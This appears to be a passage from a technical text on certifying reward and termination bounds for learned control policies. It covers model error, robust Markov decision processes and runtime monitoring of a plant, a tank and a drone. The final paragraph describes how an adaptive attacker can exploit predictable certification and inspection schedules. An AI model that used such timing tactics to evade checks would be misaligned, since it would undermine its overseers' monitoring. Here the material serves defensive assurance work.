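With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.001 and r_max = 1, the value may be off by up to 9.9 out of a possible 100. Raising γ to 0.999 increases this limit to 999 out of 1,000, which makes the bound useless.

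The bound is not overly pessimistic when the discount factor is 0.99. If the model describes a machine that earns one point per step forever, but the real machine has a 0.001 chance per step of stopping for good, the true value is 91 rather than the 100 calculated from the model.

A certificate often allows a smaller correction, because the correction depends on how much the certificate's values differ between states. For the plant with faults and repairs, rewards range from −10 to 1, so the general formula gives a correction of 109 points for γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001. But the values of the two states differ by only 50.5 points, which reduces the correction to γ · δ · 50.5/(1 − γ) = 5.0. The guarantee from the normal state therefore falls from 50.0 to 45.0. By the same argument, the guaranteed average reward falls from 0.476 to 0.424 points per step.

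These smaller corrections require the model to include every state that the plant can reach. If the engineer forgot a permanent breakdown, the certificate contains no value for that state, and the breakdown reduces the long-run average to zero, however rare it is.

An error of 0.001 is also hard to establish from data. Estimating the plant's repair probability of 0.2 to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes roughly 600,000 steps in the faulty state. The plant is faulty less than 5% of the time, so collecting that many requires recording about 13 million steps in total.

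### Why undiscounted totals are different

For a fixed number of steps n, the total effect of a model error is still limited to δ · r_max · n · (n − 1)/2, because a deviation at any step can lose at most the rewards that remain. With δ = 0.001 and r_max = 1, this limit is about 5 points over 100 steps and 500 over 1,000.

No such limit exists for the total reward until a task ends. Suppose a machine earns one point per step and ends its run with probability 0.001 after each step, so its expected total is 1,000. If the model's value for that probability is off by 0.001, the true probability can be zero, which makes the total infinite. A small error can also hide a trap, like the robot's stuck state. If the tank's pump has a one-in-a-million chance per minute of jamming while still drawing power, the expected reward is minus infinity, even though a model that omits the jamming is almost exact.

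An engineer who can rule out missing states can still calculate how much model error a particular proof tolerates. A ranking supermartingale that falls by ε per step and has a range of W still falls by at least ε − δ · W per step in the real system. For the tank, ε is 1 and W is 3.25, so termination is still guaranteed for any δ below 1/3.25, or about 0.31.

If wear lowers the pump's success rate from 0.5 to 0.3, the model's error is δ = 0.2. The expected duration is then at most 3.25/(1 − 0.65) = 9.3 minutes. The reward certificate has a range of 4.5, so the error can lower the expected reward by at most 4.5 · 0.2 = 0.9 points per minute. The corrected guarantee is −4.5 − 0.9 · 9.3, or about −12.9, while the true expected reward is −5.8.

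### Taking the worst case over many models

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single model with a set of possible ones. At each state, the certificate must satisfy its inequality for every transition distribution in the set. For discounted reward, the lower condition becomes

r(s) + γ · (lowest E[h(next state)] in the set) ≥ h(s)

If the set of models allows any error up to δ in total variation, moving probability δ from the best next states to the worst one gives the lowest average. For a task that ends, the proof of finite termination must also hold for every model in the set.

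The same approach covers an attacker whose disturbance is limited at each step, if the set contains every next state that an allowed disturbance can cause. The verifier of Zhi and colleagues already computes limits on h for each cell of noise values, so it could use the worst cell instead of the average over all cells. The bound would then hold against the attacker in the lane example, but it might not be useful for a policy that steers the wrong way at one extreme reading.

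The main drawback of robust bounds is that they are loose. Suppose the plant's fault probability lies between 0.005 and 0.015 and its repair probability between 0.15 and 0.25. The worst combination, frequent faults and slow repairs, has an average reward of exactly zero, compared with 0.476 for the original model.

That combination may be impossible. Perhaps the plant either runs hard, with frequent faults and a repair crew on site (0.015 and 0.25), or runs gently without the crew (0.005 and 0.15). The average reward per step is then 0.377 or 0.645, so it is at least 0.377 in either case. The standard robust calculation ignores this link between the probabilities because it chooses the worst ones separately at each state. Including the link gives a better bound but generally makes the calculation much harder.

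### Monitoring the assumptions

Marzari and colleagues include runtime monitoring among the tools for verifying policies over many steps. For a reward bound, the operator has to monitor the assumptions of the proof as well as the reward, because the reward may change too late to serve as a warning.

**Transition rates.** The plant's model predicts about 10 faults per 1,000 normal steps. An alarm set at 17 or more faults would go off by mistake in about 3% of such periods. If the fault rate doubled, which would cut the average reward to zero, the alarm would go off nearly 80% of the time. A one-in-a-million breakdown is too rare to detect by counting, so the operator needs early signs such as vibration or temperature.

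Comparing two independent sensors shows whether their errors are larger than the noise model allows or persist from one step to the next. A reading stuck at the sensor's limit, such as 16 g on the drone's accelerometer, should trigger an alarm immediately.

If the system enters a state outside the region that the proof covers, the guarantee no longer holds from then on. An unusually long run is also a warning. The tank's proof gives a probability of at most 0.0009 that a run exceeds 20 minutes, so a longer run suggests a jammed pump.

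**The policy itself.** Retraining the network, changing its software or switching off the smoothing noise produces a different policy, which needs a new certificate.

An alarm is useful only if the operator has a safe response, such as switching to a conventional controller. Switching changes the reward, so a bound for the whole period must include the reward under the conventional controller. If the chance of a false alarm is 3% per 1,000 steps, the plant has about a one in four chance of switching unnecessarily within 10,000 steps.

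Monitoring is harder against an attacker who knows about it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a recorded case in which there was enough evidence for certification at the third trial, before sustained interference began. Postponing the certificate until the last trial removes the attacker's advantage during the test, but the attacker still has an advantage if passing leads to a period without inspections. Checks therefore have to continue while the system is in service, at times the attacker cannot predict. A schedule generated from a public random seed does not meet this requirement, because the attacker can compute it too.
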